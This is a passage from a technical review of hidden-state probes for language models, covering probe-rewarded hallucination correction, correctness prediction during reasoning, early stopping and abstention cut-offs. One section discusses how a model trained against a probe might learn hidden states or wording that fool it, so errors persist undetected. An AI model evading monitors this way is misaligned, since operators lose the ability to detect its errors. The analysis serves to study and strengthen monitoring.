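| Retraction | the model's withdrawal of a flagged detail | whether it withdraws the part that was wrong |
| Correction | the model's replacement for a flagged detail | whether it fixes the error without adding a new one |

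None of the four probes is linear. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others use attention to weight each token. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training labels by searching the web to check about 5 million entities, then grading about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to repair the wrong ones. Unlike Obeso and colleagues, the researchers did not count unverifiable details as hallucinated.

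Gemma was bad at these repairs before training. When told that a wrong detail might be wrong, it kept the detail 39 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of its attempted corrections worked. A single attempt resolved about 17 per cent of the errors the monitor had caught, by correcting or properly withdrawing them. Using probe scores to pick the best of 256 attempts raised this to 34 per cent, while using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 raised it to only 22 per cent. The hidden states evidently contained more information about the quality of a repair than the stated ratings did, although the probes had also been trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples.

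### The training loop

In each round, the model in training, called the student, writes answers to a batch of questions. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them, and the localisation and classification probes use the copy's hidden states to pick out likely errors. For each one, the student writes 32 responses, each of which may maintain, retract or correct the detail. The frozen copy also processes the responses, and the matching probe estimates the chance that a correction or retraction succeeds.

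That estimate is the reward, with some adjustments. An unreadable response loses 0.2, and one that is vague or keeps the detail earns nothing. A correction can earn up to 0.95 but a retraction only about 0.6, because retracting is easier to learn. Training then makes the student more likely to produce responses that score above the average for the same error. If four responses earn 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, so the first two become more likely and the last two less likely. The full run took 360 updates.

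Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for the same number of rewards would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees, or 90 times as much. Their comparison leaves out the cost of labelling data for the probes, which comes to nearly $60,000 at the same fee with one search per call. With that included, Gemini would cost between five and six times as much for a single training run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

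### Where the 58 per cent comes from

The paper's main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions. This is for the trained model running with its monitor, which inserts corrections into the text as the model writes. The counts in the table are averages over three runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
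|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims it resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the drop comes from what the model writes after a correction. In *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanies the paper, Goodfire explains that later claims no longer build on the corrected mistake, and that the corrections may also make the model more careful in general. The answers became slightly less detailed, with 59 entities instead of 64, but that accounts for only a small part of the drop.

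The last row is a net figure. Of the 9.6 remaining hallucinations, the monitor caught 5.4. The model corrected about 1.2 of these and properly retracted 1.9. It also withdrew or changed 0.9 correct details per answer, which count as new errors.

Much of the reduction does not require training. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained Gemma had 31 per cent fewer hallucinations. The trained model had 58 per cent fewer when it chose the best of 32 responses to each flagged detail. With a single response, as in the test of the untrained model, it had about 57 per cent fewer, so training added roughly 26 points to the reduction. A simpler method, fine-tuning Gemma directly on the graded corrections and retractions, reduced hallucinations by 39 per cent in a single run.

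When the model resolves a hallucination, the false statement stays in the answer, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and the correction or retraction. Some corrections are less specific than the original claims. In one example, the model corrected an invented 2010 study to a general remark that numerous studies support the point, and Gemini graded this as fixed.

Training also made the model almost never keep a correct detail that the monitor had wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma kept such details in 29 to 44 per cent of cases. This happened because the reward gave no credit for keeping a detail. Nearly every false alarm therefore introduces an error into the text. In about 3 per cent of answers, a bad correction spoiled the rest of the answer. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept retracting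 its own statements about it.

Other abilities changed little. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed by no more than about a point, although accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent. When Gemini compared answers without inserted corrections, it rated the trained model's answer better in 50.9 per cent of pairs.

### Whether training spoils the probe

A probe used as a training reward may stop working as a monitor. Training reinforces whatever raises the probe's score, including changes that don't make the model more accurate. The model can learn to produce hidden states that the probe associates with accuracy while still writing the same false statements, or it can learn wording that the probe overrates. In both cases the errors remain, and the operator can no longer rely on the probe to detect them.

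The frozen copy's hidden states depend only on the text it reads, so changes inside the student affect the reward only if they change what the student writes. The student can still use misleading wording. To limit this, Prasad and colleagues had the frozen copy check each response for readability and substance, and penalised the student for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

Gemini's grades suggest that the student improved at the task. With one response per error, the share of caught errors that it fixed rose from 4 to 17 per cent during training, and the share it properly retracted from 13 to 36 per cent. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, using the same instructions, so wording that misleads Gemini could get high scores from both the probes and the evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not give an error rate.

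The reward probes worked almost equally well on the trained model's own hidden states and on the frozen copy's. When they chose the best of 32 responses using either set, the trained model fixed about 23 per cent of caught errors and retracted about a third. Before any corrections entered the text, the monitoring probes caught 62 per cent of the original model's hallucinations and 61 per cent of the trained model's.

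Goodfire's post concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment does not establish this, because the reward never depended on the student's representations and so gave no incentive to change them. The checks do show that 360 updates did not damage the probes as a side effect. The paper is more cautious and accepts that further training might lead the student to evade the probe. A direct test would train a second student on scores from its own hidden states and compare how much the probe's accuracy falls in each student.

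## Predicting correctness during step-by-step reasoning

In a long solution to a maths problem, usually only the final answer matters, but the model may write several candidate answers first. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length, often reach an answer, write "wait", and try another route, which may lead to the same answer or a different one. A probe can score how likely each answer is to be correct as it appears. The text also helps predict correctness, since longer solutions are wrong more often, so a probe has to predict better than someone who reads only the text.

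### Scoring each intermediate answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on intermediate answers from six open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH and the harder AIME competition) and a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles called KnowLogic. They split each model's reasoning into segments, starting a new one at any paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any answer from each segment and checked it against the reference answer. The researchers merged segments without an answer into the nearest segment with one, so each final segment had one answer and one correctness label. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 MATH problems produced 6,259 labelled answers, 77 per cent of them right.

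The probes read the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a segment. Zhang and colleagues included small neural networks in their search over probe settings, but selected a linear probe for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the AUROC and then the expected calibration error (ECE) for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
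|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. Even the probe trained on logic puzzles is weak on them, scoring 0.67, although Zhang and colleagues claim that every probe scores "above 0.7". The calibration error reached 0.14 for the smallest model on AIME, although they claim errors below 0.1.

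In the AIME column, all three probes trained on other datasets rank answers better than chance, but their probabilities are poorly calibrated. The precision and recall reported for this model imply that only about one in eight of its AIME test answers was right, so a probe trained on MATH, where most answers are right, will give probabilities that are too high. The AIME results come from at most 30 problems. The best AUROC in the study, above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model, comes from 104 answers to 25 problems.

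A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on long reasoning, did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But Llama writes one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples instead of 6,259, which could explain part of the difference.

They also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. Accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a segment, 69 per cent halfway and 79 per cent at its best. About 70 per cent of the test answers were right, so labelling every answer right would have been about as accurate as the probe was halfway through. Probe scores based on the hidden states may still have ranked the answers usefully at that point, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence of an early signal.

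### Stopping when the probe is confident

A model can stop reasoning early if a probe predicts that an intermediate answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accepting the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being correct passed a threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | none |
| Stop at 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
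| Stop at 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The accuracy lost at a threshold of 0.85 amounts to about two problems in 500. Always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.4 per cent for the probe at a threshold of 0.80, which used roughly the same number of tokens.

The probe could save tokens even if it could only tell easy problems from hard ones. It would stop the model at the first answer on easy problems, where that answer is usually right, and let it continue on hard ones. This would beat a fixed stopping point even if the probe could not tell a wrong first attempt from a right second one. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same chain would show how much of the result depends on difficulty.

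The experiment was also easier than live use. Gemini had the reference answer in its prompt and located the intermediate answers in finished chains, whereas live software would have to find them as the model writes. It would have been useful to compare the results with a simple rule, such as stopping when the model reaches the same answer twice.

### Predictions from the first few tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tests whether a model's hidden states early in its reasoning predict if its final answer will be correct. The study gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. A logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states predicted the outcome after 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 512 tokens. Its average AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens. The best baseline, which combined text length with the entropy of the model's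 next-token predictions, reached only 0.59.

Four tokens leave no room for any working, so at that point the probe can read little besides the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. Consider a predictor that knows only which group a problem belongs to. About 73 per cent of the right answers are to easy problems and 82 per cent of the wrong ones are to hard problems. When right answers are paired with wrong ones, the predictor therefore orders 59.5 per cent of the pairs correctly and ties on 35.5 per cent, so

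AUROC = 0.595 + 0.355 / 2 = 0.77.

Most of the probe's advantage over chance could therefore come from recognising hard problems. The probe still predicted correctness within each group, with an AUROC after four tokens of 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. However, each group covers two of MATH's five difficulty levels, so difficulty still varies within each group.

The AUROC fell for longer openings, which David attributes to a change in the sample rather than to a fading signal. Easy problems finish early, so the pool shrank from 1,500 chains at four tokens to 566 at 512, and most of those left were for hard problems. The predictor based on groups scores 0.77 on the full pool but would score 0.5 if only hard problems remained, even with no change in the hidden states. Within each group, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant.

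The labels have a more serious problem, because David stopped every answer at 512 tokens and the 566 chains that reached that length were cut off. Qwen3-8B got only about 620 of the 1,500 problems wrong, so if the 566 are its chains, cut-off answers could account for most of its errors. Related models need far more tokens when they reason, averaging about 6,900 on MATH for Qwen3-4B and 4,600 for Qwen3-14B (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026, *What Am I Missing?*). David's probe may largely be predicting which solutions will be long. That would still help predict correctness under the 512-token limit, but it would be of little use for predicting whether a reasoning model with enough room will be right.

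### Length, confidence and difficulty as rival explanations

Kirin tried more carefully than others in this group to rule out such explanations, using the looped model from the first section. In one test, he predicted correctness from the solution up to the line announcing the final answer. On GSM8K, length alone had an AUROC of 0.687, and the model's confidence in its tokens had 0.569. The two together reached 0.731, compared with 0.745 for the hidden states and 0.797 for everything combined. But the token limit had made many of these labels unreliable, and the text before that line often already stated the result.

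He therefore moved to short logic puzzles and a much earlier point in the answer. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin used the first 48 tokens of each answer, the longest opening in which at least three-quarters of the training answers had not yet stated a result. He chose this length without looking at any correctness labels, then excluded the answers that had already stated a result. Every opening had the same length, so length could no longer help predict correctness. On the remaining 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

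Difficulty explained much of that lead. A baseline using the length of the prompt and the number of rules needed for the proof scored 0.686 on the same answers. On his second set of puzzles, a baseline using six facts about each question matched the probe. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Across 31 ways of dividing the questions for cross-validation, the interval excluded zero in 16. The six-fact baseline was strict because one of the facts was which option was correct, which an operator would not know for a new question.

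The probe correctly ranked 74 per cent of 73 pairs of answers to the same question, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. Difficulty cannot explain this result, because both answers in each pair are to the same question. Kirin therefore looked at when each answer appeared. In 78 per cent of all 237 pairs in the second set, the model stated the wrong answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 per cent of the others. It seems to detect that the model is about to answer early, which usually leads to a mistake on these puzzles.

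A signal of haste may not carry over to other tasks or models, as the probe's results in two tests were indistinguishable from chance. It ranked 53 per cent of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K, where timing hardly separates right from wrong answers, and 57 per cent of 102 pairs correctly when a related model solved the same logic puzzles.

The first 48 tokens of text also contain most of this information. In addition to the word-frequency classifier described in the first section, Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-classification model, on the prompt and those tokens. It ranked 72 per cent of the 73 pairs correctly. On the first set of puzzles it scored 0.770 across questions, level with the probe, but dropped to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each solution by its first final answer instead of its last. The probe was steadier, scoring 0.777 with the new labels.

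### Answers settled before the text commits

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which option a model will choose as its final answer, rather than whether that answer will be right. The study comes mainly from Goodfire and uses much larger models than most work on probes, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The multiple-choice questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

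At each point in the reasoning, the researchers compared three ways of finding the model's answer. The first was a probe that took a weighted average of the hidden states so far, using weights learned in training. (Linear probes on a single token did no better than chance.) The second stopped the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text and named the option the model had committed to, or replied "N/A" if there was none yet.

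On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while Gemini reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, at least for DeepSeek-R1, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, because the model keeps weighing options after its answer is settled. In one history question, the probe assigned one option a probability of over 90 per cent from the outset, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

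The gap shows that the answer appears late in the text, but not that it was predictable only from hidden states. The instructions discouraged Gemini from solving the questions itself. A capable model allowed to do so would often guess DeepSeek-R1's answer to an MMLU question without reading any of its reasoning, because both models usually get such questions right.

Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations made up 2.0 per cent of steps in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains when the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent otherwise. This is a smaller difference than they suggest in their abstract, where they write that these turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. They also found no consistent tendency for a turning point to come just before or after a shift in the probe's reading.

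The probe can end the reasoning and supply the answer itself. For DeepSeek-R1, the main results show that stopping once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80 per cent saved half the tokens on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy, so 90 per cent accuracy would fall to about 87 per cent. The abstract instead gives savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond.

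A model can also settle on a wrong answer and later change it. In a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an option that fitted Python 2 rose to 90 per cent. Many steps later, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. Stopping the reasoning at 90 per cent would have kept the mistake. The probe's confidence was well calibrated on average in both datasets, but individual answers with high confidence can still be wrong.

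### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Hidden states can sometimes lead to the right answer even when the reasoning containing them ends in a wrong one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested this by copying states from a run in which the model reasoned step by step into a run in which it had to answer the same question immediately. They replaced the last state of the second run's prompt with the hidden state of each reasoning token. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

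The experiment covered 25 reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, chat models without special training in long reasoning. Transplanted states recovered the answer in 17 per cent of cases for Llama and 28 per cent for Qwen. Linear probes distinguished the states that recovered the answer from those that did not, with average AUROCs on new questions of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Across different tasks of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks, the averages fell to 0.71 and 0.67. These probes predict whether a transplant will recover the answer, not whether the model's reasoning will end correctly.

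For each question, the researchers then combined the average recovering state c⁺ and the average failed state c⁻ into a direction,

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻,

and turned the last state of the direct prompt to point along it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt turned along the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
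| Direct prompt turned along the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

In the third row, the model wrote only 19 tokens per question, about a tenth of what it wrote when reasoning. But the direction may contain little more than the answer itself, because the researchers needed the reference answer to decide which states were recovering. On a yes-or-no question, any state that happens to push the model to the right option counts as recovering. The failed states fit this reading, since turning the prompt towards their average lowered accuracy to 9 and 16 per cent, well below that of the direct prompt.

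Lucky guesses are a less plausible explanation for the arithmetic results. Llama almost never solved the multistep arithmetic problems when answering directly, but with the directions it solved more of them than it did with its own reasoning. In one example, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after reasoning, but gave the correct answer, 48, with the direction. Some states in a failed chain therefore hold useful partial results. Using them on a new question would require finding them without the reference answer. The researchers trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy was the same as without any intervention.

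### Acting on a warning during the reasoning

Luo and colleagues tried to correct reasoning chains that a probe had marked as likely to fail. At intervals, the model wrote several questions about its partial solution. A small neural network compared the hidden states before and after each question and predicted how often the model would finish correctly. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, a teacher, usually the same model, answered the best question, and the model rewrote the doubtful step.

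In the version that also used a separate model to pick out weak steps, the system intervened on 539 of 3,839 solutions, pooled over several models and three sets of maths problems. About 51 per cent of these would have ended wrong without help, compared with 21 per cent in a test that intervened on nearly every solution. The system therefore chose fairly well where to intervene, but intervening raised accuracy on the 539 by only 0.22 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 19 points in the 28 cases where all five normal runs had been wrong, but fell by 14 points in the 135 cases where all five had been right. Luo and colleagues suggest that the interruption signals doubt and leads the model to abandon sound reasoning.

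### Reading the reasoning, or sampling it again

During step-by-step reasoning, a probe on a model's hidden states may predict correctness little better than a classifier given the same text. Subhnil and colleagues' probe scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than their text classifier on hard maths problems, and Kirin's had no clear lead over the best text classifier. In mathematics, a model's own hidden states also predict its success no measurably better than another model's do. Access to hidden states therefore adds little when scoring finished solutions, although a linear probe takes less compute than a second model. The probe has a clearer advantage when the answer is already settled but not yet apparent in the text, as on MMLU, where it is mainly useful for saving tokens.

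Baselines that include voting are harder for a probe to improve on. Kirin sampled four solutions to each question and built a baseline from how many of them agreed, their length, token confidence and facts about the question. Adding the early probe changed the area under the risk–coverage curve by 0.0004, improving it on the logic puzzles and worsening it on GSM8K. The probe still had some information that agreement lacked. Among logic answers that every other usable sample agreed with, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there was little to gain.

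He also used a probe to choose which samples to finish. The model started six solutions to each of 180 hard puzzles, continued the two that the probe scored highest after 80 tokens, and returned the one with the higher final score. This method got 45.6 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 40.6 per cent when the model finished three solutions and returned the highest-scoring one, and 42.2 per cent when it finished four. With so few puzzles, the differences could be due to chance. Starting six solutions also took slightly more tokens per puzzle than finishing three (868 against 814).

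Those logic solutions were only a few hundred tokens long. Qwen3-14B averages 4,600 tokens on a MATH problem, so a vote among four samples uses about 18,400 tokens, while a probe can score a single chain as the model generates it. An operator who can generate only one chain per query can't take a vote and has to choose between a probe and a text classifier.

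## Using the signals to answer, withhold or pass on a query

An operator who has a score for every answer still has to choose a cut-off for releasing answers. The best cut-off depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose that, at some cut-off, a probe flags 70 per cent of a model's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones, and the operator withholds every flagged answer. The table shows the results of 1,000 queries for a model that gets 20 per cent of them wrong and for one that gets 2 per cent wrong.

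| | 20% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers: withheld, released | 140, 60 | 14, 6 |
| Right answers: withheld, released | 80, 720 | 98, 882 |
| Coverage | 78% | 88.8% |
| Error rate among released answers | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Share of withheld answers that are wrong | 64% | 12.5% |

Most of the weaker model's withheld answers are wrong, but only one in eight of the better model's is. Withholding answers from the better model therefore loses the operator seven right answers for every error avoided.

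Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let a released error cost E and a withheld answer cost D, for example the time of the person who handles the query instead. If p is the probability that the answer is right, releasing it costs (1 − p)E on average. The operator should therefore release it when

(1 − p)E < D, or p > 1 − D/E.

If an error is five times as bad as a withheld answer, the cut-off for answering is a 0.8 probability of being correct, and if it is fifty times as bad, the cut-off is 0.98. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work.

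If an error is five times as bad as a withheld answer, the probe in the table reduces the total loss for the weaker model but increases it for the better one. The weaker model's 200 errors would give a loss of 1,000D without the probe, while 60 errors and 220 withheld answers give 520D. For the better model, the loss rises from 100D to 142D. The rule would have avoided this increase by letting the better model give its flagged answers, which still have a 7/8 chance of being right, above the 0.8 threshold. But the rule works only if p is calibrated, and a probe calibrated on a model or a set of questions with many errors will make p too low when errors are rare.

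Suppose an answer is correct with probability p and a wrong answer costs E. If a stronger model costs S per query and is wrong with probability r, passing the query on has a lower expected cost than releasing the answer when (1 − p)E > S + rE. With r at 5 per cent and S at 0.02E, the operator should pass on any query whose answer has more than a 7 per cent chance of being wrong. The operator has to measure r on the queries that the system actually passes on, rather than use the stronger model's average error rate, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

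No probe can avoid withholding a certain share of answers. To bring an error rate μ down to a target α, a system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even if it withholds only wrong ones. Going from 20 to 5 per cent takes at least 158 of 1,000 answers, which leaves 42 errors among 842. Kotte calculated this minimum for five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA they were wrong 44 per cent of the time on average, so a 10 per cent target means withholding at least 38 per cent of answers. On NQ Open they were wrong 80 per cent of the time, and the minimum is 78 per cent. Only a more accurate model can lower these figures.

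### Aiming for a target error rate

Operators often can't quantify the harm of an error, so they set a target error rate instead. Phillips and colleagues tested how well this works for four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions without answer options. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, with 700 for training, 150 for choosing the cut-off and 150 for testing. For each target, they chose the loosest cut-off that kept the error rate among released answers at or below the target on the 150 questions used for that choice.

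They then measured how far the test results missed the targets:

TCE = average over α of |error rate among released test answers − α|,

with α running from 5 to 30 per cent. If targets of 10 and 20 per cent lead to error rates of 14 and 21 per cent, the target calibration error (TCE) is 0.025. The measure treats an error rate below the target as a miss too, although few operators would complain about one.

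The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA for semantic entropy, for a linear correctness probe at the end of the question, and for a logistic regression that combines the two scores.

| Model | Answers correct | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
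| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The strongest reason to combine entropy with the probe comes from Qwen, for which many right and wrong answers had an entropy of exactly zero. A cut-off on entropy must release all of these answers or none. If 100 answers have zero entropy and 12 of them are wrong, the strictest cut-off that releases anything still gives an error rate of 12 per cent. The probe gave many of the wrong answers higher risk scores, so a combined score can withhold some of them.

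Phillips and colleagues report that adding the probe to entropy-based scores consistently improves AUROC. Their detailed results support this for the scores that take little compute. Adding the probe raised the AUROC of token probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and that of an entropy probe in 9, but that of full semantic entropy in only 5. In principle, the combination should not do much worse than semantic entropy alone, since the regression could give the probe a weight near zero. But the researchers fitted the regression on the same 700 questions as the probe. The probe's predictions look better on those questions than on new ones, so the regression probably gave the probe too much weight. The researchers acknowledge this bias and call it mild, which would be easy to check by fitting the regression on separate questions.

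The effect on missed targets was also mixed. On TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the average TCE from 0.084 to 0.053, mainly because Gemma's fell, although Qwen's rose from 0.045 to 0.077. On BioASQ, the average rose from 0.109 to 0.156, but it fell for Ministral, the example the paper discusses at length.

Every method failed on MedicalQA. The average TCE was 0.41 for semantic entropy and 0.49 for both the probe and the combination. The models answered only 17 to 23 per cent of these questions correctly, so by Kotte's formula a perfect predictor would have to withhold about 74 per cent of Llama's answers to reach an error rate of 15 per cent. Some of the high TCEs may come from systems that released no answers, which would make them useless but not misleading. When a system releases nothing, the researchers use the model's full error rate to calculate TCE. For Gemma,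 the probe and all three combinations have a TCE of 0.657, which is about the value that using the full error rate at every target would give.

A developer could also train the model to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares this with an outside cut-off at the same coverage. The training method TruthRL led to fewer errors than putting a cut-off on the original model, but because the trained model gave better answers, not because it chose better when to decline. The paper therefore recommends putting an outside cut-off on a model that answers as well as the TruthRL model. The operator can then change the coverage by moving the cut-off, whereas a model trained to decline has a fixed coverage.

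### Questions that should not get an answer

A correctness score helps little with a question that rests on a false assumption. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which contain a false presupposition. Scores built from the models' token probabilities barely detected these questions, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58. A linear probe on the question reached 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words. On SelfAware, another dataset with unanswerable questions, the probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, but the word-only classifier also reached 0.87.

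When told to watch for false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74 per cent of the questions with false premises but also to 57 per cent of the sound ones. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35 per cent of questions that a probe scored as most doubtful, and the rates fell to 42 and 14 per cent. Wagner says this triples the precision of the objections, but in the balanced test sample the share that were justified rose from 56 to 75 per cent. If a quarter of questions had false premises, as on the forum, that share would rise from about 30 to 50 per cent, which is a useful improvement but would still leave about half of the objections unjustified.

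### Reasoning for longer before giving up

A system can use more computation on a query when its answer is doubtful, instead of withholding the answer. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy for doing this in organisations such as hospitals that keep their queries on their own hardware and have no larger cloud model available. On a single device, the policy selects whether Qwen 3.5 4B answers directly or reasons first. On a server, it selects one of four sizes of the same model family, from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

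The researchers first fine-tune each model with low-rank adapters so that its hidden states predict correctness better, then fit linear probes at the end of the question and at the end of the answer. The policy tries the options in order of cost:

1. If the question probe gives an option too low a chance of success, skip it. The last option is never skipped.
2. Otherwise generate the answer and score it with the answer probe. Accept it if the score is high enough, and move to the next option if not.
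3. If the score of the final answer is too low, withhold it and hand the query to a person.

They choose the first two cut-offs to minimise

share of wrong answers + λ × seconds per query + μ × share of queries handed over.

On the device, one percentage point of accuracy counts as worth ten seconds, so λ is 0.001. The table shows the results on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, with no queries handed over. The last column applies the formula to the paper's figures. Earlier policies of the same kind include FrugalGPT, which scores each answer with a small text classifier, and Self-REF, which trains the model to write a confidence mark.

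| Policy on the device | Accuracy | Seconds per query | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 | 0.222 |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 | 0.219 |
| FrugalGPT | 85.6% | 70.6 | 0.215 |
| Self-REF | 84.5% | 45.0 | 0.200 |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 | 0.176 |

HARISSA reasoned on 29 per cent of the questions and FrugalGPT on 75 per cent, with about the same accuracy. Over three tasks, HARISSA was 0.8 points less accurate than reasoning on every question. The paper averages three ratios to report that latency fell by a factor of 2.7, while the total time fell by a factor of 2.3. The times come from a data-centre graphics card, so a phone would be slower. With Gemma 4, which takes only 1.5 times as long to reason as to answer directly on MedQA, latency fell by a factor of 1.1.

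All the savings on the device came from checking finished answers. The cut-off for skipping an option was zero on all three tasks, so the question probe never led to a skip. The table compares the probes on direct answers with ModernBERT, a text classifier whose only input is the question.

| AUROC for direct answers | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the question's text | 0.540 | 0.573 | 0.714 |
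| Question probe | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.762 |
| Answer probe | 0.840 | 0.759 | 0.914 |

MedMCQA also contains medical exam questions, and BBH tests general reasoning. The answer probe is clearly the useful one. Its AUROC on MedQA was 0.716 before fine-tuning, so an operator who leaves the model unchanged should expect a lower AUROC than after fine-tuning. The researchers give no AUROC for a text classifier that also reads the answer. FrugalGPT's classifier reads both the question and the answer, but it is a small, older model, and a stronger one might close some of the gap.

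The server results are less convincing. On MedQA, HARISSA reached 81.8 per cent accuracy in 11.6 seconds, 12 points more than FrugalGPT or Self-REF in about the same time. But the 4-billion-parameter model alone reached 78.8 per cent in 9.8 seconds. If one accuracy point is worth an extra half-second, as the paper assumes for the server, always using that model is slightly better than HARISSA on both medical tasks, and HARISSA is better only on BBH.

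To decide which queries to hand to a person, the researchers applied the cut-off they had already chosen to the answer probe's score. On the device, this withheld 8.7 per cent of MedQA answers, slightly over half of which were wrong, but 10.6 per cent of the remaining answers were also wrong. On MedMCQA, it withheld 23.7 per cent of answers, and 22.8 per cent of the rest were wrong. A clinic would presumably want a much stricter cut-off, which would send many more queries to a person.

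### What a conformal guarantee promises

A cut-off chosen on a sample can do worse on later queries just by chance, and conformal methods allow for this. In their basic form, they apply to a model that chooses from a fixed list of options, and they return a set of options that contains the right one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent.

The procedure uses 99 calibration questions with known answers. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the 90th smallest score is the threshold. For a new question, the procedure scores every option the same way and includes those at or below the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its right option's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the calibration scores. The procedure therefore includes the right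 option at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration questions and the new one doesn't depend on their order. It holds even for a poor model, though the sets will be larger. The guarantee is an average over queries, so the sets could contain the right option 99 per cent of the time for easy questions and 60 per cent for hard ones.

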